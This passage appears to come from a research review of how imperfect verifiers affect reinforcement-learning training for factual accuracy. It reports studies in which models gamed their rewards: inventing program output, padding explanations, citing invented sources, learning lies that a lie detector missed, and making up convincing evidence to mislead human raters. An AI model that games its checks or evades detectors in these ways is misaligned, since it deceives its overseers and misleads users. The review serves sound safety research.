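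The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, and Rad and colleagues recommend particular caution about false acceptances. But in their formula, which error does more damage depends on the starting accuracy. When 13% of responses are correct, *J*/σ is 1.56 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances. When 90% are correct, *J*/σ is higher with only false acceptances, so the result may not apply to a model that already gets most of its facts right.

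### A bias towards short answers

Errors that are random for single claims may not be random for whole answers. Suppose every claim in an answer is true, the verifier wrongly rejects each claim with an independent probability of 2%, and one rejection fails the answer. A 5-claim answer then passes 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a 30-claim answer passes only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). If the reward were instead the share of accepted claims, both answers would average 0.98.

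In a large GRPO group split evenly between these two kinds of answer, the short ones would get an average advantage of about +0.40 and the long ones about −0.40, even though none contains an error, so the policy would learn to write shorter answers. No single *J* describes this verifier, because its false-rejection rate is 10% for the short answers and 45% for the long ones.

Real verifier errors are probably not independent. A verifier that misreads one page may reject several related claims in the same answer, so the errors affect fewer long answers than independent errors would. The bias against long answers also can't explain much of why biographies became shorter under Binary RAR, because nearly all of the lost claims were incorrect.

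### How much noise training can tolerate

Some models learn well despite very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, where *J* is zero, it learned nothing.

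Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Its performance collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (*J* = 0.4). *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that noisy rewards harm models less on tasks they are already good at, which could explain the difference.

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random or deliberately wrong rewards raised the MATH-500 scores of Qwen's base mathematics model but eventually lowered Llama's, and attributed the gains largely to memorization. Gupta and Joshi report that this Qwen model could reproduce the rest of 55% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 4%. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how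 much noise a typical model can tolerate.

The way errors fall within a group matters as well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and corrupted the test results in different patterns. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

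$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

which still has the right sign when *p* is below one half. Reversing 20% of groups cost less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% cost about two. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible.

Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more harm than reversing those of whole groups at the same rate. With 10% of groups reversed, the best score during training was 0.891, close to the 0.900 without noise. With 10% of individual responses reversed, it was 0.864, though only two runs tested this. One likely reason is that individual errors can give equally correct responses different rewards. If all four responses in a group are correct, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so the error has no effect. Rejecting just one gives that response an advantage of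 −1.73 and the other three +0.58. Groups with only correct responses become more common as the model improves.

Errors made by real judges can do more damage than randomly reversed verdicts. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, with one run each.

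*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately judges could mark answers to reasoning questions when given the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that using judges that were at most 81% accurate as the reward made the policy worse, while using judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

VerifyBench contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so 81% accuracy on it corresponds to a *J* of 0.62. If the errors had been random, a verifier that good should have produced steady improvement. Either the judges erred in patterns that training reinforced, or they did worse on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. MiniCheck, the specialised claim verifier, had a similar *J* of 0.64 by the earlier calculation, but its task was different, and there is no reason to expect the same cut-off for factual claims.

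### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response, and not only on whether the response is correct. Some systematic errors depend only on the question, so the policy can't cause or avoid them by changing how it writes. Others depend on something in the response, such as a word or a format, that the policy can learn to produce.

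When errors depend on the question, the damage is usually gradual. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which inadequate software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

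Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues compared several kinds of error using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers knew the true accuracy even when the reward was wrong. This is the share of new sums that each model got right on one attempt after training:

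| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
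| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe random verifier errors as delaying learning, which fits Qwen better than OLMo. After 500 steps with a verifier that rejected half its correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind. Systematically rejecting one format did almost no lasting damage, because the models stopped using that format.

Progress stopped early when the verifier accepted approximate answers. Within about 50 steps, nearly every response was close enough to pass, so the rewards barely differed and gave the models little more to learn from. The models had learned to estimate the sum, but exact answers earned no extra reward.

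A model rewarded for the keyword "Certainly" put it at the start of its answer and then usually worked through the sum correctly. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote something resembling a Python program and made up the program's output. The verifier accepted the invented number, and the model lost the ability to do the sum.

To predict which phrases would cause this kind of damage, the researchers calculated each phrase's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the responses that contain the phrase:

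$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here *S_t* is the set of responses containing phrase *t*, and *A\*_i* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response *i*. A positive value means responses with the phrase tend to be better than average. Egashira and colleagues then trained models with different phrases as triggers, including these four.

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
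|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers made the model collapse into repeating its instructions ("reason step by step") instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage disappeared, and the model learned almost normally. Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether common or rare, and accuracy stalled.

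A verifier error affects what a model learns only if the model triggers it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty reward for that word didn't affect it. The error also has to be fairly consistent. When "python" guaranteed acceptance only half the time, the models didn't exploit it.

A verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to how well the trained model performs. In one test, the verifier accepted slightly wrong answers in only one direction, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than a verifier that allowed errors in both directions, but the trained models were worse, apparently because the reward consistently pushed them in one direction.

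In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so *J* was close to zero. Qwen avoided rejection by answering in Chinese, and OLMo did so by inserting repetitive text that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. *J* still describes the signal at any moment, but the policy can change *J* by changing what it writes.

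### Whether training amplifies accepted errors

Researchers disagree about whether training makes a model more likely to produce the errors its verifier accepts, relative to correct answers. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues find that training is robust to verifier errors and that any accepted errors are inherited from the original model, while Egashira and colleagues find that training amplifies these errors.

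The argument for inheritance, which also underlies Binary RAR, is that in the ideal case, responses with the same reward keep their original proportions. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and other wrong answers 50% of the time. If training removes everything the verifier rejects, the model will give the right answer 80% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 20% of the time. The ratio between the two is still four to one, but users would see that mistake twice as often as before.

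Real training differs from this ideal because a model uses the same weights for every question. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer to one question, the update may also make the model more likely to give that answer to other questions. When the verifier rejects the answer on another question, that update makes the model less likely to give it.

Li and colleagues tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a model small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. The verifier always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong.

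When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The contrast was much sharper with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect, which is strong evidence that the shared weights caused it.

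As an approximate mathematical rule, an error tends to spread if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the model's answers overall. This overall pass rate rises during training, so an error could spread at first and then decline.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the finding could help explain why earlier studies disagree. Their model had about 100,000 parameters, and they deliberately taught it the wrong answers before training began. Even in this small setting, the size of the training steps sometimes determined whether an error grew or shrank. Gupta and Joshi suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the disagreement arises because the studies introduced different kinds of error.

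### What this might mean for facts

None of these experiments trained a model on factual claims, so applying their results to factuality rewards requires inference. Some verifier errors should be harmless. If all four responses in a group give a person's correct birth year and the verifier rejects it each time, they all lose about the same amount of reward, and most of the effect disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The error matters more when only some responses mention the year, because it then favours those that leave it out.

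In the arithmetic experiments, false rejections delayed learning but did little lasting harm, because the models could give the same answer in another format or language. False rejections of true claims about poorly documented subjects would probably do more lasting harm, because rewording a claim doesn't make it any better documented. The easiest way to avoid rejection is to leave the claim out, so the model's answers could permanently lose such details.

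If the verifier accepted only half of the true claims about village doctors, then by the rule for padding, a policy whose answers have a factual precision of 0.7 would receive a higher reward for omitting claims about these doctors. A test that used the same verifier would record the omission as an improvement in precision.

Popular misconceptions are a more serious problem because they can make *J* negative for particular questions. Suppose that many web pages repeat a false story and few correct it, so the verifier accepts the story 80% of the time and the truth 30% of the time. *J* is then −0.5 for that question. If 5% of questions have this problem and *J* is 0.8 for the rest, the average is still about 0.74, so the verifier looks useful overall even though its reward favours the false story on that 5%.

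Updates from other questions might counteract this, as they did for isolated errors in the multiplication experiment. If that result carries over to natural language, a false story about one historical figure should be less likely to spread than a habit the verifier doesn't penalize on nearly any subject, such as adding plausible details that no page contradicts. But instances of such a habit resemble each other much less closely than identical two-digit answers do, and nobody has shown that they behave the same way.

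*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a verifier accepts a misconception as true. Researchers collected 96 responses to each selected question and rewarded only the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all the training answers were corrupted, while Llama models often earned high rewards but generalised less well.

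Qwen's result may be less encouraging for factuality than it looks. A model can learn a wrong answer to one reasoning problem and still solve others, because the method matters more than the answer. With a factual question, the user needs the answer itself. A model could become more accurate on average while growing more confident in misconceptions it shares with its verifier.

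## When a model learns to exploit its verifier

A verifier's mistakes do the most damage when the policy can cause them. Suppose four biographies of the same person each make six claims, of which four are true. In three of them, the verifier catches both false claims, so each scores 0.67. The fourth attributes its false claims to a named archive, and the verifier accepts them, so it scores 1. GRPO then gives the fourth biography an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58, although all four are equally accurate.

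Training then makes invented archives more common. Once every answer cites one, measured precision has risen to 100%, while true precision is still 67%. This can happen without any planning by the policy, as long as it can repeat a feature that gets more reward than the alternatives. Because every answer now passes, the groups also stop providing any signal that could reverse the change.

Researchers found this problem early on in learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a learned model as a stand-in for true quality so that they could compare its scores with the reward that training was raising. Gupta and Joshi summarise such work as showing that a policy eventually over-optimises a learned reward, which keeps rising after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped improving or started to fall.

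Part of a rise in score can come from wording alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Some judges approve text with no content, and some policies have come to produce such text during training.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

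Measuring how much a model exploits its verifier requires a better judge than the verifier itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three large models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the judge. The task was rubric grading rather than fact-checking. Each medical or scientific question came with a list of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier judged the answer to meet. This reward resembles recall more than precision, because an answer scores higher by covering more of a fixed list.

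The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in both subjects. In each, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive model. Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges rejected:

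$$\frac{\sum w\,n\,u}{\sum w\,n}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *n* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *u* is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the policy gains ten new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak verifier, medicine | Strong verifier, medicine | Weak verifier, science | Strong verifier, science |
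|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel judged that about two-thirds of the criteria the policy was newly getting credit for were not met. If the untrained model met about 29% of the criteria, as the panel's grades suggest, the weak medical verifier had a *J* of roughly 0.6 before training and the strong one roughly 0.8. Random errors at a *J* of 0.6 should only have slowed learning.

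The policy's medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stopped improving and was 0.36 at step 450. Nothing in the weak verifier's score indicated that training should stop. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain (the paper says a quarter, but its own table gives 19%). With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed close to it.

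The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because the policy has run out of real improvements to make, even if the number of false credits stays the same. The panel is also only a better stand-in for the truth, although its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Each setting had a single run. But policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters repeated the weak medical result, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

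Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35% the verifier credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer on the same general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

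The policy therefore seems to have made more of the errors that verifiers already tended to miss, not new kinds of errors. If the same holds for factual claims, where verifiers often miss wrong details, a policy could learn to get the event right but often get the date wrong.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Under the strong verifier, the panel upheld most of the new credits. But when the same three judges graded without the rubric, they judged the answers worse than before training. They preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

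| Rating out of 7, without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% went to avoiding something bad, and only 3.6% to checking that the content was true. A person writing a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or off the point.

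The policy improved most on the criteria that carried the most weight in the reward. After training, it met 42.5% of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6%, while its score on the "avoid this" criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Even a perfectly accurate verifier would have rewarded these changes.

The fall in factual correctness is weak evidence that the model's claims became less accurate. The judges were told to base that rating on the number of false claims, with three or four errors earning a 3, so an answer nearly three times as long would score lower even if each claim were just as likely to be true. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01), so the trained model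 may have been no worse in factual precision. The judges were also told to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors, so some of their preference for the original model came from the instructions.

On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The explanation fits the evidence but is untested, because nobody retrained the policy with more weight on avoiding errors. It is also consistent with what happened under factuality rewards, where policies added true statements that had little to do with the question. In both cases, the reward gave credit for the extra material and did not penalize its irrelevance.

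### Training when the exact reward is known

Even a strong panel makes mistakes, and some may be the same as the verifier's. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward for every response. The task involves "gates", which are sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. A model has to explain a gate's decision by citing the features that determined it.

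The ten features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine a given decision. The exact reward is mainly an F1 score. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to one of these sets, and recall is the share of that set that the explanation cites.

The researchers then replaced this reward with flawed versions. One, the sufficiency verifier, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it and an explanation cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the exact F1 is 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gives full marks. A second verifier measures only recall. A third randomly misreads which features the explanation cites, and a fourth uses a language model to identify them.

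The policy was Qwen3-4B, which had a true score of 0.731 before training. These are the results after 150 steps, with two figures where there were two runs:

| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end | True score | Features cited, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
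| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.456 | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

Training scores ended up nearly perfect with both the sufficiency verifier and the language model, but the sufficiency verifier had made the policy worse, while the language model had made it about as good as the exact reward did. A developer who saw only the training scores couldn't have told these outcomes apart. The policy's explanations became slightly shorter under the sufficiency verifier, so a check for long answers would have missed the padding.

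Random misreading at a rate of 30% lowered the true score as much as sufficiency did. But the verifier's own score was also poor in that run, so a developer would have had a reason to investigate. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. Among verifiers equally prone to ranking worse explanations above better ones, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. They suggest this is because the policy can learn to produce the responses an optimistic verifier overrates, while a pessimistic verifier mostly fails to reward good responses.

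The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. In all ten repeat runs, training on sufficiency produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The loss was smaller than before, however, at between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of weights being trained, accounted for this change. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the ratio is too uncertain (1.0 to 10.5) to say how much more.

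The model trained on sufficiency kept padding on real access policies it had never seen, where it cited nearly every feature. Its F1 was the highest of any version tested because citing everything happened to score well on those policies, and only its low precision revealed the problem. These results all come from small models explaining rules, so they are weak evidence about biographies. The closest parallel in factuality would be a reward that counts accepted claims without penalizing false or irrelevant ones.

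### Training with a lie detector

A model can do everything described so far without representing any of its statements as false, so none of it need be deception. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up a case where the model is given the truth. Each of their 65,000 examples gives a model background information and a question about it, with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, the background records that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that there was any.

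The lie detector is a simple classifier that reads the activations of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. They made undetected lies worth more than the truth to represent human raters who prefer a reassuring answer when they don't know it is false. Simulated raters chose between the two replies with probabilities based on these values, and Cundy and Gleave trained policies on the choices using either DPO, or GRPO with a learned reward model.

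If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, an average lie is worth 2(1 − *d*) − *d*, or 2 − 3*d*. That is less than the value of the truth whenever *d* is above one third. A policy that told lies of the ordinary kind should therefore have become honest with even a mediocre detector. Under GRPO, honesty required a much better one:

| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
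|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the deception rate jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, lies earn an average reward of −0.1, so the policy must have learned to write lies that the detector misses. DPO is offline, so the policy gets no feedback on which of its own lies would pass. Its deception rate rose gradually as detection got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

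The KL penalty also affected honesty. When about 70% of lies were caught, GRPO produced mostly honest replies with a high coefficient, but around 90% undetected lies with a coefficient below 0.05. When about 90% were caught, the coefficient mattered much less. At 0.001, the replies degenerated into a cautious-sounding template that mentioned the topic and revealed almost nothing. Binary RAR's coefficients were about as small. Coefficients from setups this different aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a penalty of that size can't be relied on to keep a policy honest.

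The detector read the original model's activations throughout and was used only for labelling. The policy never had access to it and could evade it only through wording that the reward model had learned to favour. Freezing the model that a probe reads, as Prasad and colleagues did in factuality training, therefore doesn't rule out evasion.

The experiment provides limited evidence about lying. A reply counted as deceptive if GPT-4o judged that the background information directly contradicted it, and GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The initial fine-tuning also used the replies that the simulated raters had chosen, so when the detector was poor, the policy had already been trained on deceptive replies before GRPO began.

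### Persuading people without being right

In older examples of reward hacking, a person could usually see that something was wrong. A summariser trained on word overlap, for instance, earned high scores for text that was barely readable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training on human preferences could produce errors that people also miss. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

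The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. The programming reward imitated how people check code by giving a 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. The false-acceptance rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

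| | Rise in human approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they didn't miss the errors through lack of effort.

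Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never received the story. The policy received such a short extract that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. A policy that lacks the information it needs can't learn to answer correctly, so training can only make it more persuasive.

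Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer model and a written chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so cutting the stories does not fully explain the original result. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design because human judges often have limited information too, although their paper had not mentioned this.

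The criticism undermines the study as evidence about normal training on human preferences, but it may make the study more relevant to factuality rewards, at least for obscure subjects. When a model is asked about a village doctor whom no web page describes, the model may not know the answer and the checker may have no evidence, much as with a question about a missing story. If the reward still favours some answers over others, training can only make the answers sound better. A checker that treats all undecided claims alike would reward this less than Wen's reward models did, but many verifiers give a definite verdict even when the evidence is insufficient.

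### Whether factuality rewards teach deception

None of these experiments tested whether factuality rewards teach models to deceive deliberately, by stating things that they represent as false because the checker will accept them. Cundy and Gleave gave models extra reward for undetected lies, and Wen and colleagues didn't establish what their models believed.

The payments make a large difference. A plain factuality reward gives an accepted falsehood the same reward as an accepted truth. Suppose a model knows the answer to a question, the verifier catches a lie about it with probability *d* and wrongly rejects the truth with probability *f*. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the lie earns 1 − *d* on average and the truth earns 1 − *f*, so lying pays only if

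$$d < f$$

Equivalently, *J*, which here equals *d* − *f*, is negative for that question. Where *J* is positive, a model that knows the truth earns the most reward by telling it. Even a lie that always passes earns no more than a truth that always passes, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's setup such a lie earned twice as much.

That still allows some deception to be rewarded. Where a popular misconception makes *J* negative, a model that knew the truth would get a higher reward for repeating the misconception. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that GRPO can find and reinforce that behavior, even when the model has the truth in its prompt. If detail is rewarded, a model that has stated everything it knows also gets a higher reward for adding an invented claim that passes than for stopping. That would be closer to bluffing than to lying, because the model has no belief that the claim contradicts,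 but it would still mislead users.

Most of the errors that get through could also be explained without deception. Policies and verifiers learn from much of the same text, so a policy will often have learned the misconceptions that its verifier accepts. Training would then reinforce those misconceptions without making the model deceptive. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their models' wrong programs with a probe of internal activations. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified code from a model trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on these programs. The models may not have represented their wrong programs as wrong, or the probe may have been measuring the wrong thing, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

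On balance, a factuality reward is likely to reinforce errors its verifier misses, and much less likely to make the model generally dishonest. The risk of real deception seems greatest on questions where the verifier rejects true answers more often than false ones. A researcher could test this by applying the MASK benchmark's method before and after training, to check whether the model's rewarded answers come to contradict its beliefs more often.

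## Reducing and detecting verifier errors during training

### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust the rewards to compensate without changing the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections for random errors and tests them on mathematics.

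The backward correction works back from the verdict to an estimate of the true reward. Let *r* be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it, and let *b* be the false-acceptance rate. The corrected reward is

$$\frac{r - b}{J}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, so *J* is 0.7. The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Averaged over the verifier's mistakes, a correct response receives 1 and a wrong one 0, just as with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable as *J* approaches zero. With error rates of 40% each, the two rewards are 3 and −2, so each mistake has a much larger effect on training.

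The forward correction requires only the false-rejection rate, *f*. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by *f* (0.2 in this example) and the update for a rejected one by *f* − 1 (−0.8). A correct response then has an average weight of zero and a wrong one −0.7, so training works entirely by making wrong responses less likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate *f* by sending a random 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 9 of the 60 sampled rejections. Then about 90 of the 600 rejections are probably false, and the estimated rate is 90/(400 + 90), or 18%. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that every response the checker accepted is correct. The second assumption is reasonable for a rule that compares a number with an answer key,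 but much less so for a claim verifier such as ClearCheck, which accepts about one false claim in six.

With this estimate, the forward correction raised the average scores of four models on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training on the rule-based checker alone. Accepting TinyV's reversals without the correction lowered the scores of three of the four models.

It is unclear why the corrections help. Both only shift and rescale the verdicts, and GRPO would undo that when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this standardisation and use the corrected verdicts directly in the update. Egashira and colleagues describe the result as effectively a change in learning rate, which fits the theory that random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. Some of the gain may also come from skipping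 the standardisation, because Cai and colleagues don't test that change on its own.

A correction could matter more when the reward covers abstentions as well as answers. For example, if verifier errors have lowered the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 43%, the backward correction would restore the 50% threshold. GRPO's standardisation would not cancel this, because the correction changes the rewards for answers but not the reward for abstaining. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, and the correction requires knowing both error rates.

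Both corrections lose their guarantee when the verifier's errors depend on what a response contains, because a single pair of error rates no longer fits every response. If false answers that cite an invented archive always pass, then with the first set of error rates above, the backward correction gives each of them a reward of 1.29, while correct answers average 1. Without the correction, the false answers would get 1 and correct answers would average 0.8, so the correction slightly widens the gap in favor of the false answers.

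The corrections may still work when error rates depend less strongly on content. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the false-rejection rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, but the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. Gupta and Joshi describe a harder case, in which researchers replaced the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction on false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger, which are the errors most likely to ruin a training run.

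### Improving the verifier

The most common remedy is a more accurate verifier. In the rubric experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared other candidates before training. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the judge panel 92.6% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 92.1% and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B 90.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed only 61.9% of the time, mostly because it credited criteria that the panel judged unmet. Size is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's accuracy, and the most expensive model may be only slightly more accurate than a cheaper one.

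A verifier's higher accuracy on a test set can also bring only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language-model verifier, marks mathematics answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, yet it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A verifier that tried rules first and then a model added 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. In its developers' own tests, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. But Cai and colleagues saw losses when they used TinyV's reversals without a correction. This may be because they rechecked only a tenth of the rejections, so equally correct responses could get different rewards.

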